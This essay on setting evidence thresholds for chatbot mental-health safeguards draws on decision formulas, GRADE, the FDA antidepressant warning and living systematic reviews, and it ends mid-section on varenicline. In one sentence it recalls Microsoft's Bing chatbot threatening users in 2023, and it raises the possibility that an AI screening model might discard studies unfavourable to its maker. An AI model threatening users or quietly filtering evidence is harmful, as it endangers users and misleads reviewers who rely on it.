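How sure people are that a chatbot causes harm should not alone determine what they do about it. Frameworks often make it the deciding factor, for instance by prescribing a response only once the evidence reaches moderate certainty. That rule ignores how burdensome the response is. A driver who smells smoke will pull over without being sure of a fire, because stopping takes a few minutes and a fire could kill. The same driver would want much better evidence before scrapping the car.

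### The action threshold

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard, and p is the probability that the harm is real. If the developer adds it and the harm isn't real, users bear a needless cost, C. If the developer does nothing and the harm is real, users bear a loss, L, beyond what the safeguard would have cost them. The average losses are:

from acting = (1 − p) × C

from waiting = p × L

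Acting is better than waiting when p > C ÷ (C + L), where p is the probability that the harm is real, C is the loss from a needless safeguard, and L is the loss from missing a real harm. If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so a developer could be 90% sure that the harm isn't real and still have good reason to act.

The threshold varies greatly between safeguards. The values in this table are invented, on a scale where an untreated psychotic episode is 1,000 points of harm. L is the harm that the safeguard prevents minus the harm it causes.

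| Safeguard | Cost to each user who gets it (C) | Share of harm prevented | Harm avoided in a true case | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | 1 | 5% | 50 | 49 | 2% |
| Ending the conversation | 200 | 50% | 500 | 300 | 40% |
| Ending the conversation, if it helps less | 200 | 20% | 200 | 0 | 100% |

In the earlier example of a detector for psychosis or mania, true cases made up 6%, 39% or 86% of flagged users, depending on the detector's specificity. Given the values above, the developer could send a break reminder to everyone flagged by even the least specific detector, but should end conversations only for users flagged by the most specific one. Reminding all users would not be worthwhile for this harm alone, since only 0.07% of them were true cases.

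If cutting off distressed users hurts them as much as it helps, L is zero, and even certainty that users are in crisis would not justify cutting them off. Morrin and colleagues' doubts about abrupt refusals therefore matter a great deal. They concern users who really are ill, so a better detector would not resolve the doubts.

### Where the formula fails

The formula requires a probability, but a GRADE rating describes the certainty of the evidence, and a harm can be probable even when that certainty is very low. The people who maintain a framework would therefore have to ask clinicians to estimate the probability, and their estimates would differ. If the estimates ranged from 15% to 80%, all of them would be above a safeguard's threshold of 5%, so the disagreement wouldn't affect the decision to use it. If the threshold were 40%, some estimates would be above it and others below, so the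 estimates wouldn't settle the decision.

The threshold is harder to set when C is unknown. Nobody knows, for example, how much a lonely person loses when an AI companion becomes colder. If L is 20 and C could be anything from 1 to 20, the threshold ranges from about 5% to 50%. The keepers can then work out which values of C would change the decision and try to measure C well enough to rule some of them out.

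The losses may also fall on different people. Suppose a safeguard loses a company 1 point in revenue, while a missed harm loses users 20 points, of which the company pays back 1 in damages. The company's threshold for acting is then 50%, about ten times the threshold for everyone taken together. Even a neutral calculation can hide a conflict between users. Making AI companions less affectionate might spare a few people a psychotic episode but leave a million others slightly lonelier. Adding up points treats these losses as interchangeable, which many people would reject.

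### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks the cost of measures that may not help, and waiting risks harm that those measures could have prevented. The 2025 edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI suddenly improved. The 2026 edition describes the risk of acting too early differently, warning that it can entrench measures that don't work.

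A needless safeguard does more harm the longer it stays in place. Suppose it would last five years if nobody reviewed it, but a review would end it after three months. The review cuts C to a twentieth. If C and L would otherwise be equal, the threshold for acting falls from 50% to about 5%. A developer who can reliably undo a measure therefore needs far less evidence to start it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before passing any rule can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to look for harm, because lawyers warn them that written records of a danger can lose a court case. A company that counts signs of psychosis among its users creates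 a record that plaintiffs could use.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on romantic companions would be a substantive rule, and a duty to report incidents would be a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the reporting duty sooner. Their 15 goals for regulators include incident reports, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union required both incident reports and monitoring after release, and the United States required neither.

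Casper and colleagues say that one process rule, registering large models with the government, has a practically negligible downside. Process rules about mental health have a larger downside. To report how many users express suicidal intent, a company must infer that intent from private conversations, which Hanson objected to on privacy grounds. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Industries have abused such calls, but that doesn't make any particular call wrong.

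People on the other side fear rules that achieve nothing or do damage. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who would keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody has past data for calibrating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI. Their objection is weaker for mental health, because people have already become psychotic while using chatbots, and researchers can collect data on how often this happens and why. Casado's demand applies better, because a sceptic can fairly ask how many more people fall ill than would have anyway.

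How much evidence is enough also depends on who decides. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants policy to rest on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus, but finds that no institution exists to form that consensus about AI. Regulators who hold off until there is a consensus could therefore be delayed indefinitely.

Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. They accept historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to provoke failures as evidence, alongside observed harms. They recommend rules that generate evidence, such as adverse event reporting, and thresholds that policymakers can revise or replace. They neither support nor oppose any particular bill.

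One argument for acting on prediction alone is that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists understand explosions much better than psychiatrists understand delusions, so predictions about delusions deserve less confidence. A simulated conversation can justify an investigation or a safeguard with few drawbacks, but a restriction with serious drawbacks should normally wait for evidence from people.

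### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Guideline panels in medicine also have to decide what to recommend when certainty is low. In GRADE, a strong recommendation means that nearly all informed people would want the action, and a weak one means that many could reasonably decline it. Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation, but GRADE's guidance describes five situations in which a panel may still make a strong one. The chatbot examples here are hypothetical.

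| Situation | Medical example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that the action helps | Reverse a blood thinner in a patient with bleeding in the brain | Offer crisis help to a user who describes a suicide plan |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is not | Don't scan everyone with an unexplained blood clot for hidden cancer | Don't report every flagged user to the police |
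| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics instead of surgery | Gently question a delusion instead of closing the account |
| Two options clearly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Avoid certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Don't let a companion claim to be conscious, if trials have shown that users get as much comfort without the claim |
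| The benefit is modest, and there may be a catastrophic harm | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't let a chatbot revive a recently psychotic user's delusions from memory to seem more personal |

When someone may die, L is so much larger than C that even a small probability is enough to justify acting. Panels could abuse this by calling every harm catastrophic. The claim that heavy companion use increases loneliness fits none of the five situations, so a panel should make only a weak recommendation, such as offering users an optional daily time limit.

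### The US warning on antidepressants

In October 2002 a BBC documentary linked the antidepressant paroxetine to self-harm. The FDA then asked for the drug's trial data, and later for data on other antidepressants used in children, according to Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a US think tank. In October 2003 the agency alerted doctors to preliminary data on several of these drugs, which suggested more suicidal thoughts and attempts among young patients taking them than among those taking a placebo (FDA, 2003).

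A year later the agency ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* bases the warning on a pooled analysis of 24 trials, which lasted up to four months and included over 4,400 patients. About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, or one extra case for every 50 patients treated. No patient died by suicide. Only one trial reached statistical significance by itself, but the pooled risk ratio was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), so Khan and colleagues are wrong to write that the data failed to show statistical significance.

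The FDA first warned that antidepressants "increase the risk of suicidal thinking and behavior" in children and adolescents. Prescribers had to balance this risk against the patient's need for treatment and watch new patients closely. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults after an analysis of 372 trials with 99,231 adults, described in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026). Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo. The drugs made no overall difference at ages 25 to 64 and were protective from age 65.

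The trials are good evidence that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, but these outcomes are only a surrogate for deaths. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, object to combining mild suicidal thoughts with dangerous attempts, because thoughts predict later suicide poorly. They add that most industry trials exclude people who are already suicidal. They conclude from their own review of 13 studies that antidepressants protect adults overall and don't increase suicides among younger people.

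### Whether the warning did harm

Critics argue that the FDA's antidepressant warning frightened doctors away from treating depression. The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases in children after the warning. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of the warning's effects, 11 of which met their design standards. Several of the 11 found that young people received less mental health care and that poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths then rose markedly. The warning was meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely, but the only study that examined this found no evidence that they did. Khan and colleagues attribute 2,365 excess deaths of children and 3,593 of young adults to the boxed warning and want the FDA to remove it.

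Stone and his co-authors, all of whom used to work at the FDA, reply that the timing is wrong. Prescribing to young people fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, but suicide rates fell too. They measure the fall from 2004, when suicides among girls were unusually high. Their own table of rates allows a comparison with 2003:

| Group | Change in suicide rate, 2004 to 2007 | Change in suicide rate, 2003 to 2007 |
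|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 10–14 | −46% | −5% |
| Girls aged 15–19 | −30% | −8% |
| Boys aged 10–14 | −29% | −30% |
| Boys aged 15–19 | −13% | −5% |

Three of the four falls are much smaller when measured from the earlier starting point. But no group's rate rose, and rates should have risen if less prescribing was quickly causing deaths.

Later trends don't fit the critics' account either. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, and the sharp rise in suicides among girls began in 2013 or 2014. Stone and colleagues add that suicide also became more common among people aged 55 to 64, whom the warning did not cover. Prescribing fell in every age group up to 54 in 2005, and they attribute this partly to drug companies spending less on marketing as patents expired. Two of the three contributed research to the FDA's original deliberations and so have some stake in the answer, but anyone can check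 the public data they use.

Other work suggests the drop in treatment was temporary. *Duty to Warn* (2020) describes research in which antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years, and young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that changes in antidepressant use in the Netherlands and the UK coincided with heavy news coverage of similar warnings, but use still doubled over the decade. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, argue that opponents of the warning cited population-level studies misleadingly.

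The warning probably reduced treatment for some years, though publicity and marketing may explain part of the fall. The claim that it caused thousands of deaths is much weaker, because it relies on comparing a whole country before and after one date.

The boxed warning is still in place. The sertraline version, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Sertraline Hydrochloride*, now states that antidepressants "increased the risk" in young patients "in short-term studies", and that doctors should monitor everyone who takes them. This is closer to what the trials found, but the shorter warning omits the earlier advice to weigh the risk against the need for treatment. The UK is making its warnings more prominent. In October 2026 its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for patient leaflets and a card to go in or on the medicine box. It stressed that the aim was not to discourage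 use.

The FDA had randomised evidence about the drugs but hardly any about the warning, so it knew little about C. It also introduced the warning everywhere at once, so researchers had no comparable group of patients whose doctors had not seen it. A chatbot developer can avoid this problem by releasing a new safeguard to different groups of users at different times, in random order. The developer should decide beforehand how to measure both the intended effect and the most likely unwanted ones, such as users hiding suicidal thoughts or moving to a less careful chatbot.

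### Matching the response to the evidence

A framework could offer four responses, each needing more justification than the one before:

| Response | When to use it | Example | What it commits the keepers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | There are a few unverified reports and no clear pattern | Record accounts of users who believe a chatbot loves them | Naming someone to look again by a set date |
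| Investigate | There is a safety signal or a worrying test result | Compare chat logs with medical records | Naming the study, who will do it and what result would lead to action |
| Apply a reversible safeguard | The probability of harm exceeds the threshold for a cheap measure, even if certainty is very low | Train the model to stop affirming delusions | Measuring benefits and unwanted effects, and setting an end date |
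| Restrict | Certainty is moderate or high and the benefit outweighs the cost, or one of GRADE's five situations applies | Withdraw a companion feature from a group of users | Publishing what those users lose and letting them appeal |

The keepers need not use these responses in order. If a user describes a suicide plan, the chatbot should offer crisis help at once, whatever stage the research has reached. The keepers can also use two responses together, and should nearly always pair a safeguard based on very uncertain evidence with an investigation.

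Whether a safeguard is reversible depends on the user as well as the software. A company can switch off a break reminder in a day with no lasting effect on users. It can also restore an AI companion's old personality after changing it, but a user who was attached to the companion may already have grieved its loss.

The evidence that validating delusions worsens psychosis is very uncertain, but the illness is severe enough to justify a reversible safeguard now. Users lose little if a chatbot responds kindly to their fear without agreeing that the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts. Developers should still test how their chatbots do this, because ending such conversations would require much stronger evidence.

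The evidence on loneliness supports investigation, ideally a trial in which heavy users cut back. It also supports time limits that users can decline, but compulsory limits would restrict a companion that people value and that may be helping them. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate also warrants investigation, but it can't justify restricting anyone's use until clinicians have interviewed samples of flagged and unflagged users.

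## Keeping the evidence current with living reviews

A developer who adds a safeguard based on very uncertain evidence needs to learn promptly when that evidence changes. An ordinary systematic review soon goes out of date because it covers only the studies the reviewers found when they searched. A living review is a systematic review in which the reviewers search for new evidence on a fixed schedule and update their findings by rules they published in advance.

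### When a living review is worth the effort

The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) sets three conditions for keeping a medical guideline living, and they suit reviews equally well. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must be uncertain, and new studies must be under way or expected. Statins for preventing heart disease don't qualify because the evidence is already strong, and many rare diseases don't because hardly anyone is studying them.

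The claim that heavy use of AI companions increases loneliness meets every condition for a living review, because legislators are already regulating them, the certainty of the evidence is very low, and researchers keep publishing new studies. The claim about chatbots that validate delusions also qualifies. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate is important and uncertain, but new evidence about it will come only if OpenAI publishes more or lets outsiders examine its data. One person could watch for that without a review team.

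Living reviews are different from rapid reviews, though people sometimes confuse them. In a rapid review, researchers relax some of the usual standards to finish sooner, for example by having one person screen the studies instead of two. Researchers doing a living review keep the usual standards and continue searching after they publish. A review can be both. The study of 36 media cases that *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists among its evidence was a rapid scoping review, which can give an early picture of a problem but doesn't commit anyone to search again.

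An ordinary review update differs from a living review mainly in its timing. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cochrane used to recommend updating reviews every two years, but authors usually took three or four. A chatbot company can replace its main model several times in that period. The Australian consortium's working standard for a living guideline is to search for evidence at least every three months and update recommendations every six.

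### The Cochrane review of e-cigarettes

Butler and her co-authors maintain one of the most successful living reviews, which covers whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking and whether they are safe. Cochrane first published it in 2014, and it became a living review in 2020 with funding from the charity Cancer Research UK.

Automated searches of three large databases run at the start of every month, and the team also searches a register of trials. Two people independently screen the results within a week. The team then decides which of three situations it is in. The chatbot examples in this table are invented.

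| What the search finds | What the team does | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Tells readers that it searched | No new study of companions and loneliness |
| New studies that leave the conclusions unchanged | Lists them publicly, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias | Another small trial with a wide confidence interval |
| New studies that affect the conclusions | Also starts a full update, aiming to publish within three months of the search | A trial in which 1,600 of 3,200 heavy users halve their use |

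The last row depends on update triggers, which are conditions set in advance that oblige the team to revise the review. The team updates when the interpretation of a result or its certainty rating changes, or when a study covers a new group, product or outcome, such as the first trial in pregnant women. It isn't always obvious whether a study meets a trigger. If its result is in the opposite direction to the existing evidence, or the existing confidence interval is wide, Butler and colleagues suggest adding it to the meta-analysis to see what changes.

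Writing an update takes months, and important studies can appear in the meantime. The team therefore has rules for when to halt an update, so that it doesn't publish conclusions it already knows are out of date. It halts if new evidence would change the direction or certainty of the result on quitting, or if it points to a new serious harm. It also halts if the result on serious harms turns unfavourable, or becomes less certain where e-cigarettes had looked safer. The rules cover only the main comparisons and the most important outcomes, because the team might never publish if it halted for every minor one.

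When the team described its methods, it had completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates. Most searches therefore led only to a short notice for readers, which takes much less work than a new version of the review.

Before 2020, the review rated the evidence on most outcomes as low or very low certainty, because trials were few and had tested outdated devices. The 2020 version found moderate-certainty evidence that more people quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with products such as nicotine patches, and the November 2022 version raised that rating to high. But the evidence on harms was still uncertain in May 2022, which is partly why the team decided then to keep the review living.

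The new trials raised the certainty of the evidence, and frequent searching only let readers learn of them sooner. Certainty about safety rose more slowly, and reviews of chatbots may face the same problem, because small trials can measure quitting or loneliness but not rare, serious harms. A living review could therefore settle the question about loneliness and still leave the one about psychosis open for years.

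### Why most of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews fell behind

The e-cigarette review is unusual. *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 living reviews about COVID-19 that Cochrane had published by June 2023. The review teams had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once, and had updated four more than once.

The researchers took 16 reviews of prevention or treatment that were still officially living and compared the trials in each with a list kept by an Australian guideline team. The reviews had accounted for 118 relevant trials but left out another 119 that looked eligible. Of those, 69 came out after the latest version of the review, and 49 came out between its submission and its publication. Only one review had no missing trials.

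The median time from search to publication was 152 days, so a typical review relied on a search that was already five months old. Cochrane's editors caused part of the delay. They published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later that quickly. De Silva and colleagues link the change to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial work.

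They also interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the reviews. The interviewees said that grants ended, enthusiasm faded once their normal jobs resumed, and they had many poor studies to screen. One team retired its review because new studies kept repeating the same weak designs and gave it nothing new to report. Another author recalled waiting half a year for peer review.

Several authors believed their conclusions were still right and complained that the Cochrane Library gave them no simple way to tell readers so. Readers couldn't check this for themselves. Of the 12 reviews that teams did update, six reported changed conclusions, two reported unchanged ones and four didn't say. Teams probably updated more readily when they expected a change, so this doesn't mean that half of the neglected reviews were wrong. Still, the figures are a good reason not to rely on an author's confidence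 alone.

Only one team, which reviewed the antiviral drug Paxlovid, let readers see studies it had found after publication, by keeping a public spreadsheet of its searches. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews, and they worry that these undermine trust in the reviews that teams do maintain.

Cochrane's living reviews were nevertheless more likely to be updated than most. In an earlier study of 213 living reviews on all subjects, only 38% had been updated. The pandemic was also an extreme case, since teams started in a hurry and the urgency later passed. Chatbot research could follow a similar course if public attention moves on before the evidence improves.

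### The statistical cost of repeated tests

Even a team that keeps to its schedule faces a statistical problem. Suppose that companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A team combines the available trials, finds p below 0.05 by chance 5% of the time, and would then report an effect that doesn't exist. If it repeats the test whenever new trials arrive, it gives chance more opportunities:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | The same chance if every test used only new data |
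|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |

The middle column applies to a living review and assumes that each test adds the same amount of data. Its figures are lower than those on the right because every test reuses the earlier trials, so successive results tend to agree. A team that found new trials every quarter would run ten tests in about two and a half years. A search that finds no new trials doesn't count as a test.

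The argument for correcting for repeated testing is that people act on the first significant result they see. A team that announces a harm as soon as p falls below 0.05 will also tend to overestimate its size, as small first studies do. A simple correction is to use a stricter threshold for every test. A threshold of about 0.016 for five planned tests, or about 0.011 for ten, keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

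Opponents of correcting for repeated testing point out that the same evidence should support the same conclusion. Suppose two teams have the same ten trials, but one has tested the data after every trial and the other is testing them for the first time. If only the first team has to correct, the two could reach opposite conclusions.

The comparison with a clinical trial is also imperfect because trial investigators test early to decide whether to stop the trial, whereas reviewers don't control whether other people run more studies. Reviewers also can't plan the number of tests because they don't know how many trials will appear. A stricter threshold makes reviewers slower to recognize a real harm.

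Some current teams choose not to correct for repeated updates. In *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, Kim, Oda and colleagues (2026) plan to repeat the same analyses at each update, without special methods to account for the review being living.

For chatbot harms, whether to correct for repeated testing should depend on how people will use the result. The review can always report the ordinary estimate and its confidence interval, and state how many times the team has tested the data. An uncorrected result is enough to justify an investigation or a cheap, reversible safeguard. Before the people who maintain a framework restrict a product or write that heavy use "increases" loneliness, they should require the result to pass the corrected threshold.

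The same caution applies when a review seems to rule out a harm. Suppose the review team dismisses a harm once the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest effect that matters. Repeated tests give the team more chances to dismiss a real harm, so it should make that decision using a wider interval that corrects for them.

### Starting a living review of chatbot harms

No living review of chatbot harms appears to have been published as of December 2026, although a team may have registered one without publishing its plans. The closest substitute is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. It searched five literature databases with a validated set of search terms, ran a supplementary search, and included 119 of the 3,137 articles found. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied, and the included articles range from tests of models to conceptual papers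 on AI-associated psychosis.

A small team could start with those 119 articles and add new studies, which would save months of work. The Australian consortium describes this approach for guidelines and warns that it depends on the quality of the original review, whose questions may not match the new team's. The team should therefore check a sample of the articles the scoping review excluded.

The team should also start with only two questions, whether heavy companion use increases loneliness and whether chatbots that validate delusions worsen psychosis. Covering every harm would bring in far more studies, and several of the COVID-19 teams could not manage their workload. After finishing the first version, the team could narrow the rules for including studies further, for instance by no longer adding one-off surveys to the loneliness question. It should announce any such change before the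 next search, so that nobody can suspect it of excluding a particular result.

The sources need to cover both medicine and computer science:

| Source | What the team would find there | Special care |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and psychological databases, such as MEDLINE and PsycINFO | Trials, surveys and studies of patients | None |
| Computing libraries, such as ACM and IEEE | Tests of models and simulated users | Analyse separately from studies of people |
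| Preprint servers, such as medRxiv, PsyArXiv and arXiv | Early versions of both kinds of study | Record the version |
| Trial registries | Trials that are under way, or finished but unpublished | Ask the researchers for results |
| Company safety reports and release notes | User counts, test scores and model changes | Save a dated copy, because companies can edit their pages |

Living reviews of AI-linked psychological harm need to search preprint servers. Morrin and colleagues' analysis of 185 Human Line accounts appeared as a preprint in September 2026, and a team that searched only journals would have missed it. GALENOS, a research programme that runs living reviews on mental health, already accepts preprints in some of them. One is the review of a new type of antipsychotic drug planned in *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* (Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues,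 2023).

Siafis and his co-authors also offer a way to combine very different kinds of evidence. They analyse animal experiments and human studies separately, then ask a group of specialists to weigh the two together, considering how each might be biased. A chatbot team could do the same with model tests and patient records, since averaging a test score with a relapse rate would be meaningless.

### Search terms and timing

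The vocabulary of this field is still unsettled, so a team that searches for only one phrase could miss papers that use another. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, mention both "induced" and "associated" psychosis before choosing "AI psychosis", and Kumari and Otermans prefer "chatbot psychosis".

A safer search combines two broad lists of terms and returns papers that contain at least one term from each. One list would describe the product, with terms such as "chatbot", "conversational agent", "AI companion", "large language model" and the names of popular apps. The other would describe the harm, with terms such as "psychosis", "delusion", "mania", "lonely", "loneliness", "dependence" and "reliance". This search will return many irrelevant papers, but screeners can discard those, and a narrower search could miss relevant papers that screeners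 would then never see.

The e-cigarette team has the same problem with words such as "vape" and "pod". A search specialist regularly reviews the team's search terms, and the screeners report new ones they find. A chatbot team should do the same and search earlier years for each new term, as well as the latest quarter. It could also keep a list of 30 relevant papers and check before each search that its terms still retrieve all of them.

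Searching every three months is sensible. Monthly searches would give slightly fresher results, but a small team may soon fall behind. Of six COVID-19 reviews with a fixed schedule of four to six months, only one kept to it. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (Kennett, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), another GALENOS plan, also calls for searches every three months and allows the team to drop any database that contributed no unique studies to the first search.

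Some events should prompt an update before the next scheduled search. Kim and colleagues allow this after a major drug approval or an important trial. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a large trial, a regulator's findings, or a company's admission of a problem with a model's behavior. Morrin and colleagues found that most reported harms began between April and September 2025, and want future monitoring to relate harms to the release of new models. The cluster could reflect a particular model, or it could reflect when the accounts were collected, since the support group began collecting them in August 2025 and people may report recent events more readily. Recording model release dates beside the studies in a review would help researchers tell these explanations apart.

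### A public log and repeated checks

The log takes the least work of any part of the design, but most COVID-19 teams lacked one. After each search, the team would publish the date, the sources searched, the number of records screened, any new studies, and whether it will update the review and why. Readers could then tell whether a review hasn't changed because nothing important has appeared or because nobody is maintaining it. *Annals of Internal Medicine* used a similar system during the pandemic, publishing short alerts when conclusions stayed the same and major updates when they changed.

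When the conclusions change, the team should release a numbered version that lists the changes. Kim and colleagues plan to document changes in the included studies, estimates and certainty ratings each time. The people who maintain indicators could then quickly see whether they need to reconsider any of them.

Every quarter, the team should also check the studies already in the review, looking up each preprint for a newer version or a journal article, and each published study for corrections and retractions. Kim and colleagues will use the Retraction Watch database and journals' own websites for this. The team should repeat the check on the day it submits an update, because a quarterly check could miss a withdrawal as recent as the Egyptian ivermectin trial's.

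### Screening with AI

Language models can do some of the screening, but only after the team has tested them. Kennett and her co-authors planned to write and test prompts for GPT-4o, and to use it only where it saved effort without making the review less reliable. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen*, by Furukawa, Karyotaki and colleagues, covers the screening of titles and abstracts in a living review. Newer models may well do better, but the team still needs to test each one.

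The 3,137 records from the scoping review would make a good test set, because people have already sorted them. The test should mainly measure how many of the 119 included articles the model keeps, since a wrongly discarded paper may never enter the review, while a wrongly kept one takes someone only a few minutes to reject. Even a model that kept all 119 could have a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, so a person should still read a random sample of its rejections every quarter. The team should also repeat the full test when it changes the model, the prompt or the search terms.

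In a review of chatbot harms, the screening model may come from a company whose products are under review. There is no evidence that such a model would discard unfavourable studies, but readers could reasonably wonder whether it would. The team could use models from two competing companies and have people read every paper that either model keeps.

AI screening may save less time than it seems. Suppose each quarter brings 400 records to screen, 40 papers to read in full and ten new studies to include. If two people each spend one minute on a record, 15 minutes on a full paper and four hours extracting data and assessing bias for a new study, all independently, the quarter's work takes about 113 hours. Screening takes only 13 of those hours, while data extraction and bias assessment take 80. Using AI to extract data would save more time, but a wrong number in a results table is harder to notice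 than an irrelevant paper.

### Money and an end date

Those 113 hours amount to about nine a week, shared between two people, not counting the time to write a full update. Volunteers might manage that for a few months, but the experience of the COVID-19 teams suggests they probably wouldn't keep it up. The team should therefore secure two years of paid time before it calls the review living, including time to write at least two updates and a final version. A regulator, a health charity or a fund supported by several developers could pay for it. Funders should have no say in which studies the team includes or when it publishes, and the log should name every funder.

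Teams usually end a living review when the question is settled or new studies stop appearing. Kim and colleagues will end theirs if two scheduled searches in a row find no new eligible study. The GALENOS teams ask their specialists whether the review has answered its questions. Butler and colleagues describe a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions whose team stopped updating it in August 2022 because they considered the evidence reasonably certain.

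Chatbot research may meet none of these conditions for a long time, because weak studies can keep appearing without settling anything. The review therefore needs a fixed end date, such as two years after the first version, when the team must either renew its funding or retire the review. The website could also automatically replace the word "living" with the date of the last search if six months pass without a new log entry, so that readers don't mistake an abandoned review for a current one.

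## Raising, lowering and retiring indicators

Readers of a living review learn when the evidence changes, but someone still has to decide what happens to the indicators that rest on it. If a framework's maintainers decide only after seeing a new result, their choice will depend partly on whether they like that result. A developer may want to drop an indicator that makes its product look bad, and a researcher may want to keep one they proposed. The maintainers should therefore publish a small set of statuses for indicators, and the rules for moving between them, before the results arrive.

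### Four statuses and the rules for changing them

The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) already works this way when it rates claims that a particular gene causes a particular disease. Under its *Gene Clinical Validity Curation Process* (2022), a plausible claim with little evidence is rated "limited", and a single distinctive case can be enough for that rating. The top rating, "definitive", generally requires at least two independent publications over at least three years and no convincing evidence against the claim. An expert panel weighs conflicting evidence. A chatbot framework could also require independent studies, but not the three-year wait, because developers may replace a model several times in that period.

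Four statuses should be enough for harm indicators. An indicator is provisional when one sound study or a credible safety signal supports it but nobody has confirmed the finding. It is supported when independent studies agree. It is contested when good evidence points against it, or when someone finds a serious fault in the evidence for it, and the keepers haven't yet worked out what went wrong. It is retired when nobody should use it any more, though its entry stays public. Unlike a certainty rating, which describes the evidence, a status determines what people may do with the indicator.

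The rules in this table are only a proposal:

| Move | Evidence needed | Who decides | Safeguards tied to the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add as provisional | One sound study, or a safety signal from a series of cases | Two raters, at least one from outside the company | Only cheap, reversible ones with an end date |
| Provisional to supported | Two independent teams get the same result with the same measure in different people, and certainty is at least moderate | Outside panel, by majority | May become permanent, and the panel may consider restrictions |
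| Provisional or supported to contested | A sound follow-up rules out an effect large enough to matter, or a journal retracts a key study | Review team, within 30 days and without a vote | Cheap ones stay, and the panel reviews restrictions within three months |
| Contested to provisional or supported | The panel finds the reason for the conflict, and the remaining evidence meets the rule for that status | Outside panel, by majority | Keepers rewrite them to fit the revised indicator |
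| Contested to retired | Two independent studies rule out an effect that matters, or no usable evidence is left | Outside panel, by two-thirds | End within three months unless another indicator justifies them |
| Provisional to retired | Two years have passed without enough evidence to move up | Automatic, unless the panel votes to renew | End, and the log records "lapsed", not "disproved" |

An indicator moves to "contested" status without a vote, because a vote would let people who dislike a result delay the change. The panel should include clinicians, a statistician, people who have been harmed and people who value the product. Developers could supply data and comment on drafts but not vote. Crisis help for suicidal users should not depend on any indicator's status.

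### Psychiatric reports about varenicline

The FDA approved varenicline (sold in the United States as Chantix), a pill that helps people stop smoking, in 2006. By November 2007 the agency had linked it to 116 cases of suicidal thoughts and 37 of suicidal behaviour, including 19 deaths, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Psychiatric, Suicide Risks Lead to Warning on Smoking-Cessation Drugs* (2009). Half of these patients had a known history of mental illness, a quarter had none, and the history of the rest was unknown. The FDA's later totals were 98 reports of suicide and 188 of attempted suicide, according to Health24.

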